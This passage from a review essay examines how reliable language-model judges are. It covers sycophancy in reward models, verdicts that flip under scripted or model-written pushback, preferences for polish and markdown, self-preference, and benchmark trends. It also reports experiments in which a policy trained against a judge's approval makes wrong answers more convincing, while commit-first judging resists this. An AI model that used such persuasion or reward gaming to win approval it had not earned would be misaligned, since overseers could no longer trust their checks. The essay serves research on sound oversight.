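Crowd workers showed a similar pattern. Five people without internet access compared each agreeing answer with an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception, so they weren't simply enjoying agreement with their own views. Many could presumably have found the truth with a search engine, so they were "unable to check" only under the conditions of the experiment.

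The reward model also made some errors because its input included no instruction to put truth first. When the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the same model became better at picking them, so it already had the information needed to avoid those errors.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 human choices from a collection used to train reward models. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes the finding about agreement look less worrying. They examined three collections, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less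 agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Sharma and colleagues' collection, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third. It was often largest where the user was right, so that agreeing was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was +23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another. The preference for agreement evidently depends a great deal on who is choosing and what they think they are choosing for.

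This weakens the idea that people generally reward flattery, but it doesn't undermine the experiment with misconceptions, where every agreeing answer was wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later found that people working under time limits accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had trained on human preferences.

More direct evidence comes from *No Free Labels* (2025), in which Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found that judges were worse at grading the questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with human graders looked good. Supplying correct answers helped. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, agreed with human graders more closely when given correct answers written by people than the stronger GPT-4o did when given answers written by a model. A reference answer might also help an inattentive judge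 by directing its attention, but the link to questions the judges couldn't answer points to missing knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research showing that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

Outside such controlled comparisons, it is often impossible to tell which failure occurred. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The best attempt scored 37 out of 100. It looked the most like a real ruling, but its legal analysis was deeply flawed. An automated examiner gave too much credit for style and length and sometimes gave fatally flawed rulings close to a passing score. It may have lacked the legal knowledge to spot the flaws, or it may have had that knowledge but been swayed by the form.

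### Verdicts under pressure

An argument can persuade a model more easily in conversation than in a side-by-side comparison. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model a conflicting answer from another model. The models accepted the other answer more often when it came as a user's reply than when they saw both answers together and had to choose. Adding detailed reasoning made the reply more persuasive, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Tests in which someone argues back may therefore overstate how easily ordinary judges, which read the answers once and decide, are swayed.

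*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, is the largest recent test of this kind. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged such things as whether a text was toxic or written by an AI. Each judge then faced up to ten rounds of pushback on its first verdict. The scripted pushback ranged from mild doubt to a made-up report that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest condition, another model wrote each challenge in response to the judge's last reply.

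Without pressure, small changes such as repeating the question altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts on average. The headline figures under pressure are far higher, at 25% to 71% with scripted challenges and 62% to 91% when a model did the persuading. A snapshot after ten rounds shows less change, with about half of the original verdicts still in place even against the model. Stability under repetition was also a poor guide to stability under argument. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts without pressure (2%) but changed 44% under sustained pressure.

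On the tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the truth, as did 70% when a model was persuading. The researchers conclude that a judge's tendency to give in outweighs any honest reassessment. The percentages alone don't establish that, because a judge that starts out right on 60% of yes-or-no items and then changes verdicts at random will make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The figures for scripted pressure may therefore show only that the judges couldn't tell good challenges from bad ones, which would still be a serious weakness. Some of the changes were also more reasonable than they look, because a judge that believed the report that three reviewers disagreed had a reason to reconsider.

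The researchers selected borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety task, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the persuading model changed about 70% of verdicts on both kinds of sample. The study included no comparison with people. The researchers acknowledge that most judges in use today give a single verdict and probably never face pushback. The results apply more directly to automated appeals, or to consultancy and debate, where arguing before the judge is part of the design.

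Judges were talked round most often when deciding whether an AI had written a text. Nothing in the text settled the matter, so they had to rely on style. Verdicts were also least stable on the items where the nine judges had initially disagreed. This suggests that judges are easier to talk round when they cannot check the answer.

The answer being judged can also contain persuasive arguments. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found that rhetoric raised the scores of wrong mathematics solutions by up to 8% on average, and that larger judges were not much more resistant.

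### What would make the bias a precursor

The bias counts as a precursor only if it shares a cause with the feared failure and persists in better judges. It should also grow when a policy is trained against the judge.

If judges fall for polish and for plausible errors for the same reason, the judges most prone to one should also be prone to the other, and a remedy for one should reduce both. So far, the remedies look different. Commenting on each answer separately helped Llama 3.1 notice faults it could already find, while Krumdick and colleagues' judges benefited from knowledge they had lacked. But nobody in these studies tried both remedies on both problems, so a common cause remains possible.

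Whether the bias persists in later judges depends on how it is measured. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was wrong about four times as often on LLMBar's adversarial pairs as on the natural ones. If a later judge got only 5% of adversarial pairs and 0.5% of natural ones wrong, its bias would be smaller for practical purposes, but it would be wrong ten times as often on the adversarial pairs. For training, the absolute error rate matters more than this ratio because it determines how often the policy is rewarded for a bad answer. A fair test also needs new pairs, since those that researchers selected for fooling ChatGPT may be easier for later judges than newly built ones.

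| Test | Precursor reading predicts | Artifact reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same judges on compliance and on errors they can't check | Weakness on one goes with weakness on the other, and remedies carry over | Little connection among judges of similar ability |
| Stronger judges on newly built pairs | The bias persists or grows | The bias fades |
| Pairs that nobody filtered | The bias is still plain to see | Little of it remains |
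| A policy training against the judge | The judge accepts more wrong answers as training goes on | No lasting rise, or a better judge removes it |

Even if an effect grew during training, that would not by itself show what caused it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness. After 10 training steps, the resulting models differed by 0.34 percentage points in how often they agreed with users inappropriately. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points, and it went in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect was still modest, and the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went both ways. Some judges' criteria also explicitly favoured agreement, so a model could have learned to agree by meeting those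 criteria, without exploiting any failure to check its answers.

### Why a missed instruction is indirect evidence

A judge can usually check compliance just by comparing the answer with the instruction, which explains why so many failures there come from overlooking a violation. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4's trouble with answers of exactly 23 words, which may have come from a real inability to count reliably. The fear with stronger models is that the judge will be unable to check the policy's answers, or will be talked round by it.

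This makes the inference from one to the other unreliable in both directions. Suppose the earlier judge, which accepted 10 of 40 wrong answers, overlooked the fault in eight of them and was unable to check the other two. A checklist that stopped it from overlooking faults would cut its false-positive rate from 25% to 5%. The judge would then do very well on a test like LLMBar, but it would still be unable to check the other two answers, and a policy training against it would have only errors of that kind left to exploit. So the feared failure could still occur after the bias fades, and a bias that persists may be due to a bad habit that has little to do with missing knowledge.

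The best case for a connection between overlooking evidence and being unable to check is that a judge swayed by assertive prose when the evidence is on the page will probably also be swayed by it when there is no evidence to consult. Overlooking therefore suggests which wrong answers will win, and so what a policy is likely to learn. The connection is limited, though, because a judge that can't check would still be guessing even if it ignored tone altogether.

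The distinction between overlooking an error and being unable to check for it also becomes less clear as the work gets longer. A judge that can verify any single line of a program, but has time to check only a random tenth of the lines, will find an isolated error about one time in ten. It is effectively unable to check the program, although no single line is too hard for it. Polish could also influence which lines a judge reads, since a tidy section with confident comments seems less likely to need checking. In long tasks, the habit that makes a judge miss a broken format requirement could therefore also let serious errors through. Whether this gets worse depends partly on whether judges' capacity for close reading grows as fast as the amount of work policies produce.

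## Whether better judges outgrow the bias

The argument that the bias is an artifact starts with how researchers found it. ChatGPT scored very low on LLMBar's adversarial pairs largely because the pairs were filtered against it, and GPT-4 did far better, especially with written rules in its prompt. Many failures on such pairs happen because the judge overlooks the non-compliance, which closer reading would fix. Developers have good commercial reasons to make models read instructions closely, and they can train judges against any weakness that remains. If this is right, judges should by now be close to the human benchmark of 95% on the adversarial pairs, and they should also do well on new pairs that nobody filtered against ChatGPT.

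### LLMBar scores since 2023

Scores on LLMBar's adversarial pairs have risen. *IF-RewardBench* tested 15 judges on those pairs, and *VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues, 2026) tested two small judges trained for that paper. The table compares some of these results with earlier ones.

| Published | Judge | How it judged | Adversarial pairs correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT | Plain prompt | 32.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
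| 2023 | GPT-4 | Plain prompt | 73.1% | Zeng and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Best prompt | 82.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | Direct comparison | 86% | Jeong and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt stressing compliance | 88.7% | *IF-RewardBench* |
| March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompt stressing compliance | 88.1% | *IF-RewardBench* |
| March 2026 | GPT-5 mini | Prompt stressing compliance | 85.3% | *IF-RewardBench* |
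| March 2026 | Qwen3 8B | Prompt stressing compliance | 78.7% | *IF-RewardBench* |
| March 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt stressing compliance | 43.9% | *IF-RewardBench* |
| March 2026 | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Reward model, scores each answer | 88.1% | *IF-RewardBench* |
| October 2026 | Qwen3 14B with VERA | Immediate verdict | 70.18% | Xu and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Qwen3 8B with VERA | Immediate verdict | 64.95% | Xu and colleagues |

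A fairer comparison shows a smaller improvement than the rise from 32.0% to 88.7%. The March 2026 prompt told judges to put instruction-following first and to ignore length unless it mattered for that, so those scores should be compared with GPT-4's score with its best prompt. They also count every pair equally, which would have raised GPT-4's score from 82.8% to about 84.5%. Gemini 3 Flash therefore makes about a quarter fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, and closes about 40% of the gap between GPT-4 and the human benchmark. Some of LLMBar's labels are debatable, so there may be little room for improvement above 90%.

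Small models have improved more. In 2023, Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 43.4% with its best prompt. Qwen3 now scores 78.7% with 8 billion. This matters for training, where developers often want a small, cheap judge. But the judge that Xu and colleagues trained from Qwen3 8B scored only 64.95%. Their judges had to give a verdict immediately, whereas the Qwen3 judges in the March tests probably reasoned at length first. The training and prompts also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. A judge built in 2026 to answer quickly can do worse on these pairs than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt in 2023.

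### What filtering and contamination do to the trend

LLMBar includes pairs chosen because ChatGPT misjudged them. Some of those mistakes are common to many judges, and others are quirks of ChatGPT. A later model without those quirks will score better on the pairs even if it has just as many quirks of its own.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Each of its pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model to the same question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of pairs correctly when GPT-4o had written the answers, but only 44.8% when it had written them itself. The Claude pairs were harder in general, but GPT-4o's score dropped much less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's. Claude was 7.7 points ahead of GPT-4o on the GPT-4o pairs and 9.1 points behind on the Claude pairs, a swing of almost 17 points.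 If judging their own answers lowers both models' scores equally, the handicap is about 8 points each.

Contamination can also raise newer models' scores. LLMBar's pairs and labels have been public since 2023, so these models may have seen them in training. RewardBench, a widely used ranking of reward models, includes LLMBar pairs, which gives developers a reason to train for this kind of test. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination behind scores of up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Nobody has shown contamination on LLMBar, but the results for Skywork-Reward-V2 are suspicious. This reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, matches DeepSeek-V3.2 on LLMBar but scores far below it on IF-RewardBench's own questions.

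Filtering and contamination both exaggerate how quickly judges are outgrowing the bias. Filtering distorts the comparison between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Flash less than the one with ChatGPT, but GPT-4 came from ChatGPT's developer and may share more of its quirks.

### Separating bias from ordinary mistakes

A judge's score can rise because it makes fewer mistakes of any kind, so a higher score doesn't establish that its bias has shrunk. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to separate bias from error in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, and shows bias when something irrelevant to quality changes its verdict. An example of bias would be a judge that knows 0.9 is greater than 0.11 but is swayed by an answer that begins "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater".

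Their test starts from 500 human-labelled pairs for each of 12 biases, including length, invented citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone and flattery. They add the irrelevant feature, use a strong model to remove pairs where the feature changed which answer is better, and count how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts change. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, changed 35.2% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 10.2%.

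This is better evidence for the artifact reading than the LLMBar trend, because it leaves out mistakes the judge was making anyway and doesn't rely on pairs chosen to fool an old model. But two models from different companies are hardly enough to establish a trend, and losing one correct verdict in ten to irrelevant features is still a lot.

### Preferences that have not faded

*Judging the Judges* found that position bias has almost disappeared in newer judges, while formatting bias remains strong. It gave five judges, released in 2024 and 2025, pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Its bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks the same kind. When the two answers were identical, the preference for either position was at most 0.04. The scores below show the judges' preferences when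 two answers had the same content but only one used markdown, and when one answer was padded to almost three times the length.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the five judges, has the weakest preference for markdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable, has the strongest. Position bias may have been easier to fix because position is unrelated to quality, whereas people slightly prefer formatted answers, so training on their choices could exaggerate that preference in a judge. The same judges recognised when an answer had been cut short in 88% to 100% of cases, so they can prefer markdown and still notice missing content. The preference may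 act mostly as a tie-breaker, which would be enough to teach a policy to use markdown but not enough to explain why a judge would choose an answer that doesn't follow instructions.

*Auditing the Judge*, a more recent audit by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, reflects less well on GPT-4o. It looked for possible biases in cases where judges disagreed with people. It then took cases where they agreed, altered the presentation and checked whether the judge changed its choice. EconoTimes reports the figures in *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). Recasting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, a professional tone 15.4% and technical jargon 8.3%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts for lists and, in a separate test, 36.6% when answers changed in length.

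These figures are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's near neutrality in the table. Rewriting an answer as a "comprehensive" list may add substance as well as formatting, which would justify some reversals. The audit also started from real disagreements between judges and people, so it may have found the presentation changes that affect judges most, whereas the other study chose its biases in advance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results can't show what happens as judges improve.

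*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports a small but clean test of current judges. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon marked identical human-written texts under different filenames. Filenames suggesting that an AI wrote the text tended to lower the marks, though Claude on average preferred them. A text labelled "Chen" received about 0.05 less than the same text labelled "Sergey", a difference at the edge of what the test could detect. Irrelevant cues evidently still affect leading models, though the effect here was very small.

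### Do judges favour their own answers?

Judges may also favour their own writing. Simply counting how often they do so is no use, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones in both orders. Its self-preference is

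β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is the share of comparisons in which it chose its own answer both times, and ρ₀ is how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. The highest self-preference score was +0.31, for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which picked its own answer in 74% of comparisons, where the baseline was 43%. The lowest was −0.23, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 13 models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a worse one, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three showed little bias either way. The researchers sometimes describe stronger models as more biased, but their own comparison shows no clear relationship between answer quality and self-preference.

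The measure can also make weak judges look fairer than they are. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero only because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders. β also doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for a particular style. Every outside pair counts towards ρ₀ with each answer in turn as the designated one, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them will therefore appear to prefer itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise found that the style of the answers influences self-preference. Part of this bias may thus be the familiar preference for polish, with what counts as polish differing between judges.

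Greater capability alone does not remove the bias. Asking four of the most biased models to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity cut their bias (β) by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the other three must have improved much less on average. Asking models to reason before judging sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Ranking answers by the constraints they meet

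IF-RewardBench tests compliance on newer and harder material than LLMBar. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, such as a word limit, a format or a required tone. Some instructions depend on earlier parts of a conversation or on a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model and comes before the user's first message. One model wrote eight answers to each instruction, and people marked which constraints each answer met. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more, so nobody has to decide whether breaking a word limit is worse than using the wrong tone.

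Judges ranked the answers in two ways. In one, they compared answers two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into ratings like those used in chess. In the other, they received a checklist and marked each constraint as met or not. If an instruction has *n* constraints and *j*<sub>k</sub> is 1 when the judge thinks constraint *k* is met and 0 otherwise, the answer's score is

*r* = (*j*<sub>1</sub> + … + *j*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*.

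The results use Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a completely reversed one. If there are no ties, the judge ranks a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly.

| Judge | τ, comparing answers | τ, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
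| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 0.133 | Not applicable |

When comparing answers, Gemini 3 Flash orders about 76% of pairs correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 64%, although both got at least 88% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right. Llama 3.3 70B drops from 83% on LLMBar to barely better than guessing.

In these results, judges had trouble noticing violations, but they were much better at confirming that a constraint was met. This is not evidence that the old bias toward polish has returned, because polish gave judges little basis for choosing between the answers. The same model wrote all the answers to a given instruction, the annotators removed pairs with large differences in style, and the better answer was the longer one in 49% of pairs.

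The checklist asks the judge about each constraint separately, which tests whether its mistakes come from overlooking constraints. It raised τ by about 0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, but by 0.11 to 0.18 for the larger open models. The stronger judges apparently overlook less, as the artifact reading predicts. But even with the checklist they remain well short of people, so many of their remaining mistakes seem to come from an inability to check the constraints.

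Instructions in which the system prompt conflicted with the user's request produced failures as bad as any in LLMBar. Most judges preferred answers that obeyed the user, though the system prompt should take priority. DeepSeek-V3.2's τ was −0.47 and GLM-4.6's was −0.57, so both put roughly three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini reached only 0.16 and 0.21. The judges seem to lack the rule about which instruction takes priority, or fail to apply it. Polish doesn't explain this failure. A judge can be very good at catching known kinds of compliance mistakes and still do worse than chance on a new kind.

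Such weaknesses can have only a modest effect in practice. The researchers also had judges pick the best of eight answers to 300 fresh requests from a chat service. Answers chosen by GPT-5 mini in direct comparisons met 86% of their constraints, and those chosen by Llama 3.1 8B met 80%, a much smaller difference than Llama's 43.9% on LLMBar would suggest. Again, one model wrote all eight answers to each request, so there was probably little variation in polish to mislead the judge.

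### When the judge has to know the answer

JudgeBench tests correctness instead of compliance. Its main set has 350 pairs on general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one with an often subtle mistake. Because the same model wrote both, style is little help in telling which answer is correct.

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when it first worked out its own answer. Tan and colleagues call the lower score no better than random guessing, which is slightly unfair because a judge has to choose correctly with the two answers in both orders, and one that guessed each time would score about 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and o3-mini, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

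These scores are old. A judge's accuracy on JudgeBench closely followed its ability to solve the same problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of them, and models have since become far better at mathematics and programming, so the best judges should now do better than o3-mini did. But small judges have not caught up. Xu and colleagues' 2026 judges scored 57.2% with 8 billion parameters and 62.1% with 14 billion.

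Within subjects, solving and judging ability matched much less closely. GPT-4o judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. The mathematics result may overstate GPT-4o's judging ability, because guessing is easier with two answers than with an open question. The programming result is harder to dismiss. A model can apparently write a working program more reliably than it can spot the fault in someone else's.

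Judges do not seem to get better at assessing compliance and correctness at the same rate. On LLMBar, which tests compliance, GPT-4o scored 86%, less than three points below Gemini 3 Flash. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 24 points. LLMBar leaves little room for improvement, which explains some of the difference. A better comparison comes from giving the same judges the same training and testing them on both benchmarks.

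Xu and colleagues' experiment does this. VERA looks at a judge's internal activations, the numbers inside the model, just before it gives a verdict. For each possible verdict *c*, it calculates

*v*<sub>c</sub> = average activation when *c* was right − average activation when *c* was wrong.

VERA rates a new verdict as more reliable the more closely its activations point in the direction of *v*<sub>c</sub>. Further training on 31,340 human comparisons then corrects mistakes most strongly where this estimate was low. VERA improved the scores over the better of two standard training methods as follows.

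| Judge | Gain on LLMBar | Gain on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.1 points | 1.6 points |

The 8B model's gain on JudgeBench is well within the variation between training runs. Learning from corrections seems to have made these judges better at using abilities they already had, but not much better at finding errors in hard problems. If so, judges could approach the human level on LLMBar and still be unable to check the work that matters most to the argument about oversight.

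### Training judges against their biases

Developers can reduce the preference for polish through training, without waiting for more capable models. In 2024, Park and colleagues built training pairs in which the attractive answer was wrong, and these reduced judges' bias. Zhou and colleagues object that many of the wrong answers contained general errors rather than targeting particular biases. Their own training adds a known irrelevant feature to the worse answer, so that the judge learns not to treat that feature as a sign of quality. They report less bias with little loss of general judging ability, both for judges that write out a verdict and for reward models.

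In the LLMBar table, Llama 3.1 8B scores 43.9%, worse than chance, when it is prompted to judge, and 88.1% when it is the base model for Skywork-Reward-V2. The base model is the same size in both cases, so a small model does not have to fail this test. This counts against any version of the precursor reading in which weak judges unavoidably prefer polish.

But such training may not carry over far. The reward model learned to get LLMBar's kind of pair right, either by losing the bias or by learning what such tests look like, but with a τ of 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, it still can't rank ordinary answers by how many constraints they meet. Training can also make judges worse at other tasks, as Xu and colleagues' method did on some safety questions.

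### Fixed answers

A judge can agree with people about one generation of answers but not the next. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had agreed well with people about earlier stories. When the judge compared 60 pairs of stories by newer models, it preferred the reasoning model's story in 59, while people preferred it only 55.2% of the time. There is no right answer about which story is better, and a judge that always sided with a slight majority could produce a similar result. Still, no one could have predicted from the judge's earlier record how one-sided it would become.

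A list of known biases may also be incomplete. *BiasScope* (2026) used a language model to search for features that sway judges, then used the biases it found to build a harder version of JudgeBench. Training a policy on a judge's verdicts can also find such features, but the policy keeps changing its answers in response to what the judge rewards. A judge that scores 88% on a fixed set of pairs might stay accurate during this training, or the policy might soon produce mostly answers like the ones the judge wrongly preferred in the other 12%.

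## Whether training against a judge makes wrong answers more convincing

To find out whether training against a judge makes wrong answers more convincing, researchers have to train a policy on the judge's verdicts and then compare the judge's approval with an answer key that neither model has seen. Testing the judge on a fixed set of answers isn't enough.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stands still

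The *pass rate*, *P*, is the share of a policy's answers that the judge accepts. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *t* the judge's true-positive rate and *f* its false-positive rate, then

*P* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

The judge in the earlier example accepted 54 of 60 correct answers and 10 of 40 wrong ones, a pass rate of 64%. If the policy's training leads the judge to accept 20 of the wrong answers, the pass rate rises to 74%. A developer who sees only the pass rate will think the policy has improved by ten points, although it still gets 60 answers right.

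Subtracting the accuracy gives the approval that the policy hasn't earned:

*P* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a*(1 − *t*).

This excess is largest when the judge accepts everything (*t* = *f* = 1), where it equals 1 − *a*. A policy that is right 60% of the time can gain at most 40 points this way, and one that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5. This limit holds because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so experiments can only show how close training comes to it.

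The excess can be small even when the judge is unreliable, because accepting wrong answers raises it and rejecting correct ones lowers it. A judge that made ten mistakes of each kind in a hundred answers would have a pass rate equal to the policy's accuracy. The false-positive rate is a better measure of whether wrong answers have become more convincing.

### A model that trains on its own verdicts

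*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) measured all of these quantities before and after training. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, was both the policy and the judge.

For each training question, the model wrote four answers. It then acted as judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The final test used 1,319 new questions, and a program compared the final number in each response with the known answer.

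The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge ended up passing almost every answer, even though four in five were wrong. The pass rate exceeded accuracy by 73.5 points, more than nine tenths of the largest gap possible at that accuracy.

In the least affected of the three runs, the true-positive rate stayed at about 96%, while the false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. There were also no more correct answers than before, so by the formula, the whole increase in approval came from wrong answers.

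Since the policy and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the model from before training judge the new answers to a sample of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate still rose, from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. In another control, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of being accepted by the judge. Accuracy rose by about three points and the excess barely changed, which suggests that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

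The wrong answers that won approval after training were shorter on average than those that had won it before. They were neatly laid out, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic. These errors were different in kind from those that fooled judges on LLMBar, and a rule against long or heavily formatted answers would not have caught them.

The effect does not appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the effect. Their pass rates rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy did not change significantly. In the other two runs, neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect, perhaps because it judged its own answers much more strictly. It accepted only 13% of the wrong ones at the start, which gave the policy fewer accepted errors to learn from.

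### The errors also fooled other judges

A policy might learn to exploit a quirk of one judge, in which case any other model could catch it. Zhou tested this by showing the answers from the least affected Qwen run to judges that were not used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
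| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

After the policy was trained, every judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers, including larger judges and those from other companies. Llama's false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, compared with 26 for the training judge, so part of what the policy learned was probably specific to Qwen models. Llama also accepted a smaller share of correct answers, and could barely distinguish them from wrong ones after the training.

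Requiring three judges to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 47%, the product of their separate acceptance rates. Zhou attributes the difference to all three judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. When the three judges were used together as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all of them, and the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

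Choosing answers by a judge's approval has a similar effect, even without training. Zhou had a smaller Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. For a program picked at random, the judge's approval exceeded the real success rate by 20 points. For the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap was 59 points, although these programs passed their tests only slightly more often (29% against 27%). Training goes further than selection because it can change which answers the policy produces, but both favor errors that the judge misses.

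### Making the judge answer first

The judge in these experiments, Qwen3 4B, solved 93% of the problems when its reasoning was switched on and it couldn't see the policy's answer. It was therefore missing errors that it could have found, so Zhou looked for a way to make it use this ability when judging.

When told to solve the problem before scoring and to reject an answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout in both setups.

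Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer first biases the judge's own calculation towards it. But the new procedure also rejected any mismatch automatically instead of leaving the final decision to the judge, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole difference. In the rerun with Gemma, the judge that solved the problems also had up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for its reasoning, while the ordinary judge had 256. The higher limit could account for some of the improvement there.

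A simple argument explains why committing first can work so well. Let *s* be the judge's accuracy when it solves the problems itself. If its answer doesn't depend on the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

*f* ≤ 1 − *s*.

With *s* at 93%, a judge that solves the problem independently can have a false-positive rate of at most about 7%, and usually much less, because two models that are both wrong often give different wrong numbers. The 71.9% rate is ten times this limit, so the judge was not solving the problem independently when told to recompute.

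The method also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the Qwen experiment with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The policy no longer learned to be convincing, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

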